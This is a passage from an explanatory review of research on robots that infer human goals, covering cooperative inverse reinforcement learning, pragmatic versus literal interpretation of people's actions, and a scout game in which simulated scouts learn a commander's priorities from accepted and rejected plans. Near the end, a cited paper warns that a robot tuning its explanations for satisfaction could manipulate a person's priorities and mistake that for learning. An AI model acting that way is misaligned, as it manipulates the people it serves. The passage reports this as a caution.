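The robot is pragmatic because the rule it uses describes someone trying to inform it. It chooses the action with the highest expected *Q*, averaged over the objectives it considers possible and what the person might do next.

The remaining equation defines *Q* itself. It is a Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into the reward now and the value of everything that follows:

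*Q*(*s*, *b*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ) = *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ) + γ × E[*Q*(*s*′, *b*′, *a*ₕ′, *a*ᵣ′; θ)]

E stands for the expected value, and the dashes mark the next state, belief and actions. The equations are circular, since the new belief depends on *Q* and *Q* depends on the new belief. Fisac and colleagues solve them backwards from the last step of the task. At each step, they find a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

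All this assumes that the person knows *b*. Fisac and colleagues suppose that people can work out *b* from the robot's behaviour, and they treat people's errors in doing so as part of the noise in their choices. A later extension that uses a particle filter drops this assumption.

### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. The person and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The team earns a reward only for making the recipe the person has in mind, which the person cannot or will not tell the robot.

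In one run the person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that salad is more likely. On the second turn the person waits. A literal robot assumes that people act as if it already knew the recipe. Under that assumption, someone who wanted salad could wait and leave the spinach to the robot, so waiting is only weak evidence for soup. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot gives salad a probability of 80 per cent, and expects a person to wait half the time if they want salad and every time if they want soup. After the person waits, it still gives salad a probability of 67 per cent.

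A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear. If it expects such a person to wait only 5 per cent of the time, the probability it assigns to salad drops to 17 per cent. The person does the same thing in both versions of the run, but only the pragmatic robot makes soup.

Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal with four possible recipes, starting from an even prior.

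| Simulated person's reliability | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the simulated person's choices are so noisy that most of the teaching is lost. At β = 5 teaching more than doubles the success rate. The simulated person followed exactly the rule that the robot assumed, so these figures show what is achievable when the human model is right. We also can't tell from them whether the robot's interpretation made the difference, because both the person and the robot change between columns.

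In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in a similar simulated cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes. The table below gives the percentage of successful meals for each combination. "Noisy" means the person follows the noisy-choice rule.

| Simulated person | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal person | Robot expects a noisy literal person |
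|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Rational literal person | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy literal person | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Most of the gain comes from the person's teaching, which helped with every robot. A robot that expected a rational literal person did as well with a teacher as the pragmatic robots did. Pragmatic interpretation had an advantage mainly over the robot in the last column, which treated too much of what the teacher did as noise.

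Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked on screen with a literal and a pragmatic robot. Over all the trials, the pragmatic robot was only marginally better (p = 0.08). It was clearly better when there were five possible recipes, though each person tried that version just once with each robot. Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic robot. The researchers had told participants which robot expected teaching, so the study avoided the main difficulty a robot would face elsewhere, not knowing whether the person is teaching. Many participants still said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots.

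### When the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. In their example, a robot must learn whether people may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it watches someone for whom the routes over the grass and the pavement are equally good. Before watching, it gives a probability of one half to the grass being allowed.

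The person takes the pavement. If grass is forbidden, a literal person will always do that. If grass is allowed, they will do it half the time. A literal robot therefore gives "grass is allowed" a probability of

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = ⅓

A pedagogic person who knew that grass was allowed would always walk on it, to show that it was allowed. A pragmatic robot therefore reduces to zero the probability of seeing them on the pavement if grass is allowed. When it does see them there, it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden.

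If the person is teaching, the literal robot has learned less than it could have. If the person is literal and grass is allowed, the pragmatic robot has a 50 per cent chance of becoming certain that grass is forbidden. More evidence will not correct this mistake, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. When the pragmatic robot has to guess whether grass is allowed, it does no worse than the literal robot, since both guess "forbidden" after seeing the person on the pavement. The mistake does harm when the robot could have asked. The literal robot still assigns a probability of one third to grass being allowed, so a question is worthwhile, but the pragmatic robot assigns zero and so seems to have nothing to ask about.

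Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two mistakes is never worse than the other, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Call the literal human H₀ and the pedagogic human H₁. The literal robot R₀ is the best possible partner for H₀, and the pragmatic robot R₁ is the best possible partner for H₁. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. If *U* is the payoff, then:

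1. *U*(H₁, R₁) ≥ *U*(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best partner for H₁.
2. *U*(H₁, R₀) ≥ *U*(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. *U*(H₀, R₀) ≥ *U*(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best partner for H₀.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The proof does not require the person to be rational or even a good teacher, only that their teaching does not make matters worse. This does not mean a robot should always be literal, because the first line favours the pragmatic robot when the person is teaching. The proof also does not show how large any of the differences are.

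### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan used the 60-person coloured-tile experiment to measure how large these effects are with real people. Both robots watched each route and had to guess which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. The pragmatic robot used an established model of teaching, with settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match these demonstrations.

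As the theorem implies, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, which under the theorem should not happen if the pragmatic robot has the right model of them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the robot did not benefit from expecting people to teach, even when they had instructions to do so. These people were teaching another person, and they may treat a robot differently.

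Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences between people. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest did not, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They got a similar result when each simulated person could switch between teaching and simply doing the task from one step to the next, in proportions estimated for each real participant.

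They admit that this is only a partial explanation. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead with a ten-point drop, so the real participants must also have departed from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified.

*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) suggests how varied those ways might be. Thirty-four people watched videos of two simulated robots learning to clean a room and to push a box of medicine, and said how they would help. Some would have praised or corrected the robot, some would have demonstrated the task, and others would have given it a map. Some would deliberately have done nothing, to let the robot become independent or to check what it had learned. Waiting indicated soup in ChefWorld, but from one of these teachers it could mean "carry on". The participants could not intervene, so their answers show how they intended to teach, not how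 they taught, but a pragmatic robot depends on such intentions.

### Why better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot's guesses by replacing its teaching model with the one in which people switch between teaching and doing. This model predicted people's routes far better than either of the simpler models, but the robot's guesses did not improve.

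They use a small example to show that a model that predicts actions better can even make worse inferences. In a kitchen version of the example, three people want soup and six want salad. Of the three who want soup, two fetch a blender and one waits. Of the six who want salad, four fetch spinach and two wait. Model A gets these proportions exactly right, so it expects a third of each group to wait. Model B wrongly expects two-thirds of the people who want salad to wait.

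Model A clearly predicts better, but model B can lead to a better inference. Suppose the robot starts from an even prior and sees someone wait. With model A, its probabilities stay even, while with model B it gives salad a probability of two-thirds. That matches the actual proportion, since two of the three people who waited wanted salad.

The example relies on a second mistake, the even prior. Twice as many of these people wanted salad as soup, and model B's error happens to make up for the difference. With the correct prior, model A would give salad 67 per cent and model B 80 per cent, and model A would do better. The danger remains, because a robot seldom has the correct prior or an exactly correct model. A model can also improve its predictions by capturing habits that people share whatever they want, such as pausing before each move, and those habits carry no information about the goal.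 Researchers therefore need to test both how well a human model predicts behaviour and how well a robot infers goals with it. The problem is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the human model and how people actually behave.

### A person the literal robot cannot correct

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what they want. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

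Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 20 per cent, and the person, who wants that shape, puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do the same half the time, so the literal robot's estimate rises only to one third, and it completes the tall shape by putting its own block on top. The person had no better first move, because starting with a block on top would have ruined the wide shape. It doesn't help if the robot assumes a more rational person, because placing the block at the side is a rational start to either shape. The person can't get the wide shape whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below one third.

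A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the tall shape to start on top, because nobody who wanted the wide shape would start there. If the person places the first block at the side instead, the robot concludes that they want the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Starting on top takes no extra work, because the person can finish the tall shape in either order.

Lazarski and Fisac see this as a reason to prefer pragmatic robots even if the model of the person is inaccurate, because pragmatic robots respond more to what the person does. That is true for someone who knows the convention. But a literal person who wants the tall shape will put the first block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape.

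If 20 per cent of people want the wide shape, the literal robot, which always builds the tall one, satisfies 80 per cent of people whether they teach or not. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone if they all teach, but only 60 per cent if none of them do. The two robots satisfy the same share of people when half of them teach. In the coloured-tile data, the teaching model was the better fit for 70 per cent of the people who were told to teach and about 10 per cent of those who were not, so which robot does better could easily depend on what its users have been told.

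An average also doesn't show which people get the wrong shape. People who want the wide shape never get it from the literal robot, whereas those who get the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can learn to start on top next time. The pragmatic robot is therefore more attractive for repeated use by the same person than for a single encounter with a stranger. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so it is unclear how quickly people would learn the convention.

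### Agreeing on what actions mean

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their equations can have more than one solution. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The convention that seems natural is to press the button that matches the object, but the reverse also works. If the person expects the robot to bring the red object when they press blue, they will press blue to get red, and the robot will be right to interpret it that way. Both conventions are solutions, but if the person follows one and the robot follows the other, the robot will bring the wrong object every time.

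People often settle such matters by choosing whatever stands out, as when two friends who have not fixed a time both turn up at noon. Lazarski and Fisac build this into their method by starting from what a literal person would do. A block at the side is already slightly better evidence for the wide shape, and the reasoning about teaching turns this into a firm convention. The method works only when every goal can have its own signal without extra effort. They leave cases where one action has to stand for two goals to future work.

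The players could also develop a convention through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game many times, while the person's goal may change from round to round. With the paper's algorithms, the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share in every game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. A commander on a single mission cannot meet the guarantee's two conditions, which are that the person also follows a particular learning algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after each round.

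Milli and Dragan suggest improving how people teach instead, by making robots that are easier to teach. Training people to teach may also help. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports a controlled study of 20 novices that tested training with augmented-reality guidance. Robots that learned to handle blocks from trained people's demonstrations had a success rate 63 percentage points higher than those that learned from untrained people, even after the guidance had stopped. Two months later, the trained group's robots were still ahead by 24 points on one new task and 39 on another. These robots were learning a skill rather than a person's priorities, but the results suggest that people can learn to teach better and retain what they learn.

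### Making the calculation manageable

The original way of solving a CIRL game quickly becomes impractical. It pairs each robot action with each possible plan for the person, where a plan specifies one action for every possible objective. With three actions for each player and six recipes, there are 3⁶ × 3, or 2,187, options at every step. Malik and colleagues used the fact that the person knows the objective and can respond to the robot's plan. Their program works out the person's response directly, so it only has to search the robot's three actions. With three recipes, the time needed fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved six in about 0.3 seconds.

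Their method also allows for noise in the person's actions, but it still has to plan for every belief the robot might form. Lazarski and Fisac's method avoids this, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player, but it applies only to tasks in which a single action can reveal the goal.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) went much further by giving up the fixed point. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The researchers built a model of the player from 18 recordings of five people, with a human helper present in half of the recordings. They then trained the assistant to work well with that model. One part of the assistant's neural network predicts the plan and another predicts the player's next action,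 and the assistant uses both to look ahead. If people in the recordings did anything to inform their helper, the model could learn it without any theory of teaching. Assistants trained with simulated players that only tried to build as well as possible did worst.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the assistant, with another assistant that imitated human helpers, and with an expert human helper. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant often removed the others. Breaking one block shows an objection only to that block, so the assistant was inferring more from the action than its immediate effect. But Laidlaw and colleagues did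 not compare it with an otherwise identical assistant that took such actions literally, so we do not know how much of its advantage came from such inferences.

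## Learning priorities from accepted and rejected proposals

Laidlaw and colleagues built their model of a Minecraft player from recordings of people. Yuan and colleagues instead specified by hand how a commander's priorities determine whether the commander accepts a plan. During a single game, their scouts estimated those priorities from which of their plans the commander accepted or rejected, the only feedback available to the scouts.

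### The Scout Exploration Game

The game map is 20 × 20 tiles. Three simulated scouts start from a base in the bottom right corner and must find a safe path to the top left. They cannot see what a tile contains until one of them comes close. The possible bombs are loops of devices joined by wires, and the resources are gold bricks. Before the game starts, the commander receives one of seven missions, each with its own goal weights. Four missions have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and in one, everything matters except the gold.

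In *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), the commander sees these weights and a running score for each goal on the screen next to the map, but cannot steer the scouts directly or tell them the weights. In each round, the three scouts each propose a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each one, giving eight possible combinations of answers. A scout whose route is accepted follows it as far as the terrain allows. If the route is rejected, the scout makes a new plan with the updated weights and carries it out without asking again. If it had to ask again each time, the commander could keep refusing until the right route came up, and the scout would never need to understand the mission.

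Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts face about 10¹²⁶ possible courses of play, more than the 10¹²³ in chess. That figure reflects the difficulty of planning a route. Learning the weights is a much smaller problem, because the four percentages add up to 100, so only three are unknown, and the scouts get three answers each round. A scout that knew the list of seven missions could in principle identify the right one from three reliable answers to well-chosen questions. The scouts did not have the list, and commanders make mistakes, but the small number of unknowns is a large part of why a short game can be enough.

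### Proposing the best plan instead of the most informative one

The scouts judge a plan by simulating how the game would end on each map version they have sampled and averaging the results. A plan's worth is a weighted sum of these outcomes, so the scouts need only their average estimate of each weight to find the best of the plans they compare.

The scouts then propose the plan they rate best. A program that chooses its own questions would normally pick the one it expects to learn most from. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because the most informative proposal is usually also the one the scouts are least sure about. It might be an excellent route under one set of weights and a terrible one under another. A commander who keeps seeing such routes may conclude that the scouts are unreliable, and cannot tell what they are currently aiming for. If the scouts instead propose the plans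 they rate best, and all three walk past suspicious devices, a commander with a bomb mission can see at once what is wrong.

With this choice, if none of the best routes passes any gold, the scouts learn little about how much the commander cares about gold. A commander who approves everything to get the game over with creates a more serious problem. Each proposal reflects the scouts' current weights, so indiscriminate approval pushes them further towards whatever they already favoured. Unlike Bhat and Shi's model, the scouts' model does not allow for acceptance that does not reflect what the person wants. Yuan and colleagues did not test scouts that asked the most informative question, so it is unclear whether the clearer proposals were worth the lost information.

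### Learning from the answers given

The first part of the learning method assumes that a commander is more likely to accept a proposal if the team would do better with it than without it. This is the noisy-choice rule applied to two options:

P(accept) = exp(β₁ × worth with) / [exp(β₁ × worth with) + exp(β₁ × worth without)]

Dividing the top and bottom by the first term gives a simpler form:

P(accept) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β₁ × gain)]

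The gain is the difference between the two worths. If *d*ₖ is the difference the proposal makes to goal *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that goal, the gain is the sum of *w*ₖ × *d*ₖ over the four goals. When the gain is zero, the commander is equally likely to accept or reject the proposal.

The scouts look for the weights that make the commander's answers as probable as possible. They do so by gradient ascent, which means changing the weights a little in the direction that raises the (logarithm of the) probability fastest. For an acceptance, calculus gives a slope of β₁ × [1 − P(accept)] × *d*ₖ for each weight. For a rejection the slope is −β₁ × P(accept) × *d*ₖ. Both cases fit into one formula if an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0:

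change in *w*ₖ = η × β₁ × sum over proposals of [answer − P(accept)] × *d*ₖ

The learning rate η sets the step size. The term in square brackets measures how far the answer was from the scouts' prediction, so an answer they predicted with high confidence changes almost nothing.

Suppose the mission's priorities are 40 per cent each for time and bombs, and 10 per cent each for exploration and resources. The scouts start with 25 per cent for each and propose three detours. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

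| Proposal | Time | Exploration | Bombs | Resources | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout 1 inspects a device | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | Accept |
| Scout 2 fetches gold | −1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | Reject |
| Scout 3 explores a corner | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | Reject |

With equal weights, each detour has a gain of 0.25 × (−1 + 2), or 0.25. If β₁ is 4, the scouts estimate a 73 per cent chance that the commander will accept each one. Under the true weights, however, only the detour for the device is worth the time, with a gain of 0.4. The other two each have a gain of −0.2.

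The acceptance is 0.27 higher than the scouts expected, and each rejection is 0.73 lower. With η = 0.02, the change in the weight for time is

0.02 × 4 × [0.27 × (−1) − 0.73 × (−1) − 0.73 × (−1)] = 0.095

The same calculation adds 0.043 to the weight for bombs and subtracts 0.117 from each of the weights for exploration and resources. The four weights then add up to 0.905, so the scouts raise each by the same amount to bring the total back to one. The resulting weights are about 37 per cent for time, 32 for bombs, and 16 each for exploration and resources.

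The estimated priority of time has risen more than that of bombs, although no scout offered to save time. Two of the three answers rejected a delay, but the scouts could not tell whether the commander disliked the delay or did not care for the gold, so the rule attributes the rejections to both. Later rounds can separate the two explanations, for example with gold directly on the route.

The rule also treats the three answers as independent. If two scouts propose to inspect the same device, a commander may accept one proposal and reject the other because one inspection is enough. The rule would count that rejection as some evidence that bombs matter less.

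This method keeps a single estimate of the weights, whereas the Bayesian methods described earlier keep a probability for every possible set, so the scouts have no measure of how certain their estimate is. Unless the designers reduce the learning rate over time, a surprising answer in round 15 moves the estimate as far as the same surprise in round 1. That would help if the mission changed halfway through, but it also lets one careless click late in the game spoil a good estimate.

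### Learning from the answers withheld

The second part of the method makes the scouts pragmatic. They assume the commander is trying to teach and compare the three answers they received with the seven other combinations the commander could have sent.

They imagine a commander who knows how the first update works. Such a commander can predict where each combination would move the scouts' weights, and tends to send the one that brings them closest to the true weights. If *m* is a combination of answers, *g*(*m*) is the set of slopes that the first update calculates from it, and *w*\* is the true set of weights, the model is:

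Q(*m*) ∝ exp(−β₂ × ‖*w* + η*g*(*m*) − *w*\*‖²)

The expression between the double bars is the gap between the scouts' weights after the first update and the true weights. Squaring the gap for each goal and adding the squares gives the distance the commander wants to make small. The coefficient β₂ measures how reliably the commander picks the most helpful combination.

The scouts now look for the true weights that would make the answers probable on both counts, as a judgement of the proposals and as a lesson. Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*, works through the derivation. The logarithm of Q has two parts. The slope of the first is 2β₂ × [*w* + η*g*(*m*) − *w*\*], and the slope of the second is the same expression averaged over all eight combinations, each counted according to its probability under Q. When one is subtracted from the other, *w* and *w*\* cancel out. Adding what remains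 to the first update gives:

new *w* = *w* + η*g*(*m*) + 2β₂η² × [*g*(*m*) − average *g*]

The scouts need *w*\* to calculate the average, but *w*\* is what they are trying to learn, so they use the result of the first update in its place.

In the example, with β₂ set to 30, the model gives a probability of 36 per cent to the combination that the commander actually sent and divides the rest among the other seven. The complete update then produces these weights:

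| Goal | Start | After the first update | After both | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 25% | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| Exploration | 25% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| Bombs | 25% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Resources | 25% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

The close match with the true weights comes from the step sizes chosen for this example, and one round would rarely get this close. The table does show that the second part moves the weights further in the same direction as the first.

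This is always true for individual answers, because the extra term has the same form as the first update, except that it replaces the chance of acceptance with the average answer under Q. An acceptance still moves the weights towards what the proposal offers and a rejection still moves them away, but the sizes of the steps differ. A scout that used only the first update, with a learning rate 50 per cent higher, would reach nearly the same weights, with 43 per cent for time, 35 for bombs and 11 for each of the others. To show that reasoning about teaching improves the scouts' learning, an experimenter would therefore have to compare them with literal scouts whose learning rate had been tuned just as carefully.

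The reasoning stops at this level. The scouts assume that the commander expects them to take replies literally and does not realise that they infer more. Yuan and colleagues consider this about as much recursion as people can manage. Even this much is demanding for the commander, who would have to know the scouts' current weights and predict the effect of eight different replies.

### How the scouts explain themselves

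A commander can correct the scouts' priorities only after noticing that they are wrong, which isn't always obvious from a route drawn on a map. So the scouts can add an explanation to each proposal. A brief explanation might be that a route is among the top 1 per cent of sampled routes for saving time. A full explanation also covers what the scout would sacrifice to save that time, such as exploration and resources, and how the scouts' weights have changed.

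The planner supplies the content of each message, such as the current weights and what the route would achieve. A separate program chooses the wording from templates. Some templates mention a target, some compare the plan with an alternative, and some are shortened versions for messages the commander has seen before. Research on chimpanzees inspired the shortened versions. Some chimpanzees raise an arm to invite play because the gesture used to come just before a playful hit.

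After every round, the commander rates how satisfying the proposals and explanations were. These ratings partly reveal the commander's taste in explanations, which may change during the game. The program tracks this taste with a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for estimating a changing state from indirect evidence. It then picks the template it expects the commander to find most useful.

Satisfaction is convenient to measure, but it differs from understanding. A commander may prefer a short, confident message to one that exposes a mistake in the scouts' weights. Both groups that received explanations in the experiment had the adaptive version, so the experiment did not test whether adapting the wording helped.

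### What the experiment found

Psychology students at two Californian universities played the game in a web browser. Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned each student to a group that received no, brief or full explanations. The scouts learned and planned in the same way in all three groups. Every second round, the students used sliders to estimate the scouts' current weights. Every fifth round, they said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts were to cause harm.

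The main measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the four goals. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The results below cover 135 students, 45 in each group.

| | No explanation | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the scouts' final weights with the true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
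| Point at which people's estimates of the scouts' weights settled | No improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average length of game | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |

The scouts' estimates improved significantly from start to end in every group, and were significantly better with explanations than without. The estimates settled about a quarter of the way through the game, after roughly four rounds, or a dozen yes-or-no answers. That is much less data than the hour of comparisons some other methods need.

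Although the scouts' estimates had largely settled by this point, they were not necessarily right. The remaining dozen rounds added little, and on average the scouts were still well short of a perfect score. *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, an article from BIGAI, the Beijing institute where some of the researchers work, describes the scouts as having aligned with the user by this point, which overstates how much they had learned.

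How far the scouts fell short depends on how one reads the correlation. Four goals form six pairs, and guessing would put half of them in the right order. If no goals are tied, a correlation of 0.2 means that the scouts ordered about 60 per cent of the pairs correctly, 0.4 means 70 per cent, and 0.5 means 75 per cent. Yuan and colleagues present the 60 per cent as evidence of quick alignment in all three groups, but without explanations the scouts were only slightly better than chance.

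Ties between goals make the scouts' learning look worse than it is. Suppose a mission gives bombs a weight of 70 per cent and each of the other three goals 10 per cent. Scouts that correctly put bombs first but give the other three slightly unequal weights would score only 0.5 or 0.71, depending on which version of the coefficient the researchers used. At least two of the seven missions contained ties. The score of 0.5 with full explanations may therefore reflect fairly good learning, but 0.2 is poor under either version.

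A ranking also does not show how large the differences are. Scouts that gave bombs 28 per cent of the weight and the other goals slightly less would get the same score as scouts that gave bombs 70 per cent, if both ranked the goals in the same order. The first group would pass up many detours that the commander wanted.

The way Yuan and colleagues selected participants makes their results somewhat less certain. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, they excluded 19 for failing attention checks during the game. They then removed another 13 whose alignment scores were unusually low or high at some point, four from the group without explanations, two from the group with brief explanations and seven from the group with full ones. Removing people based on the outcome being studied makes each group look more consistent than it was. The gap between having explanations and having none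 is large enough that it would probably remain if these 13 were included, but their games may include some that a designer would most want to see, in which the scouts badly misread their commander.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The game guaranteed that the scouts would reach their destination and made catastrophic mistakes unlikely, so people had little reason to distrust the scouts, whatever the scouts said. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether explanations would affect trust in a robot that could fail.

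### Why explanations improved the scouts' learning

All three groups had the same learner, so the better estimates must have come from better answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people understand the scouts' current weights and choose answers that would correct them. This would fit the second update, which assumes the commander is teaching with the scouts' current estimate in mind.

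Two results count against that explanation. The scouts that gave explanations were ahead a quarter of the way through the game, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well people understood the scouts' weights until halfway. People who received full explanations also understood the scouts better than those who received brief ones, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from them. If good answers depended on knowing the scouts' weights, the scouts should have learned the most from the people who knew those weights best.

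Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the second result. The extra detail may have been too much to take in alongside the map and three proposals, or people may not have needed it to find the best of only eight possible replies. Both are plausible, but a simpler possibility is that people mainly used the explanations to learn what each route was for. Without an explanation, a commander had to work out from a coloured line on a half-hidden map whether the route would save time or uncover a device. A commander given even a brief explanation could read that the route was good for saving time and compare that with the mission. The scouts would then learn more even if the commander was judging each proposal on its merits and not trying to teach them.

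If so, brief explanations are the better choice when the aim is only to inform the scouts. A round took about two minutes with full explanations and 1.4 minutes with brief ones, including time for the researchers' questions. Full explanations would still be worth the extra time if the commander needed to know what the scouts were likely to do next. People who received no explanations didn't get better at judging the scouts' weights during the game, even though they watched around 15 rounds of proposals.

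### Whether the theory of mind made a difference

The experiment compared forms of explanation, not ways of learning. The article contains no comparison with scouts that used only the first update, or with scouts that had no model of the commander and simply raised the weight of whatever an accepted route contained. The results therefore show that a system with a theory of mind can learn something about a commander's priorities in a few rounds, but not that the theory of mind was responsible for the learning.

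The closest thing to such a comparison comes from earlier work on the same learning method. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared a learner that considers the teacher's intentions with one that takes each example at face value. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the learner that considers intentions learns faster from a helpful teacher. They also tested both learners with people. In the experiment, described in Yuan's thesis, participants chose example moves to teach a program which squares of an 8 × 8 grid held rewards. The program that took the person's helpfulness into account did better.

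This makes it more likely that the second update helped the scouts. But on the grid, people chose which example to show, so their choice could reveal a lot about what they wanted to teach, whereas the commander can only say yes or no to routes the scouts have picked. A commander who judges each route honestly will often give the same answers as one who is trying to teach, and when that happens the scouts gain little from telling the two apart.

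The second update assumes that students know the scouts' current weights. This is a particular problem for the students without explanations, whose slider estimates suggest that they did not. In the coloured-tile task, Milli and Dragan's robot gained nothing from expecting people to teach, and the same could well be true here. A fair test would give some commanders literal scouts and others pragmatic ones, with the same explanations for both groups and a learning rate tuned separately for each type of scout.

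### What the scouts did not have to learn

Like the programs that watched the gem mazes, the scouts needed little data partly because the researchers had already given them the four goals, a way to predict how any route would affect each goal, and a formula for the commander's choices with its coefficients set. Providing these required designers who knew the task well, but not a large dataset about people.

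Such a list is harder to write for ordinary life. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, points out that people's preferences for chores such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher can vary almost endlessly. If a commander cared about something outside the four goals, such as keeping the scouts together, the scouts would still attribute every answer to time, exploration, bombs and gold.

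The students also knew their weights unusually precisely. They could read the exact percentages on the screen, and they had sliders for entering percentages when the researchers asked what the scouts believed. The same sliders could have sent the true weights to the scouts in the first round, but Yuan and colleagues ruled this out to imitate situations in which people and machines represent goals differently. Few people could state in percentages how much they care about speed and thoroughness, but those who couldn't would also find it harder to give consistent answers. The experiment shows how well the scouts learn from someone who knows exactly what they want, which is probably easier than learning from someone who is still deciding.

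In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods still treat a person's aims as fixed, although a robot's behaviour affects what the person expects and wants from it. They propose that a robot should track the person's trust, comfort and satisfaction and try to improve them, for instance by slowing down when the person seems uneasy. They also warn that a robot can use the same means to manipulate people. The scouts already choose their wording according to how satisfied the commander is. This was harmless in the game because the weights on the screen could not change. If a commander were unsure what mattered, a persuasive explanation could win approval for a route by changing the commander's priorities, and the scouts would mistake that change for having learned what the commander wanted.

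The correlations do not measure how well the team performed. When the same route is best under many different weights, scouts can estimate the weights poorly and still choose it. When two routes are nearly equal in value, a small error can make the scouts choose the worse one, but this has little effect on the score. Errors matter most when the scouts are badly wrong about a goal that strongly affects the choice of route. To find out how often this happened, one would compare the team's final score, weighted by the true mission, with the scores of scouts that knew the mission from the start and of scouts that kept 25 per cent for every goal throughout. According to BIGAI, the researchers also hope to extend the method to physical robots and to a household robot that carries what it has learned about a person from one chore to the next. Such a robot would have many more rounds to learn from,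 but it would also have to work out which of the person's priorities apply to each new chore.

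## Detecting a person's false beliefs about the shared task

When Ben picked up the anchovies, the shopping robot could only guess how likely it was that he had mistaken the tin for another. A robot in the same room as someone can often judge more accurately whether that person has a false belief, because it can keep track of what they have had a chance to see.

### Keeping two records

The robot needs one record of where things are and another of where the person thinks they are. *UserHarness* (2026), which has a language model reason about people's beliefs, gives simple rules for the second record. People who see a change believe it, those who don't keep their old belief, and everyone acts on what they believe, even if it is wrong.

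Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, applied similar rules to a household robot. The robot keeps one record of where things are and another of where the person believes they are. Both start as the same map of the house, and the robot updates its own from its camera. When it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, because it cannot reliably judge the direction of a head across a room. It then copies to the person's record only the objects that are in their view and not behind a wall. When the person reappears after being out of sight, the robot assumes a plausible route between the two sightings and adds what they would have seen on the way.

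The robot then compares the records and counts an object as unknown to the person if it is more than a set distance from every place the person expects an object of that kind. A language model picks out the unknown objects that matter for what the person is about to do.

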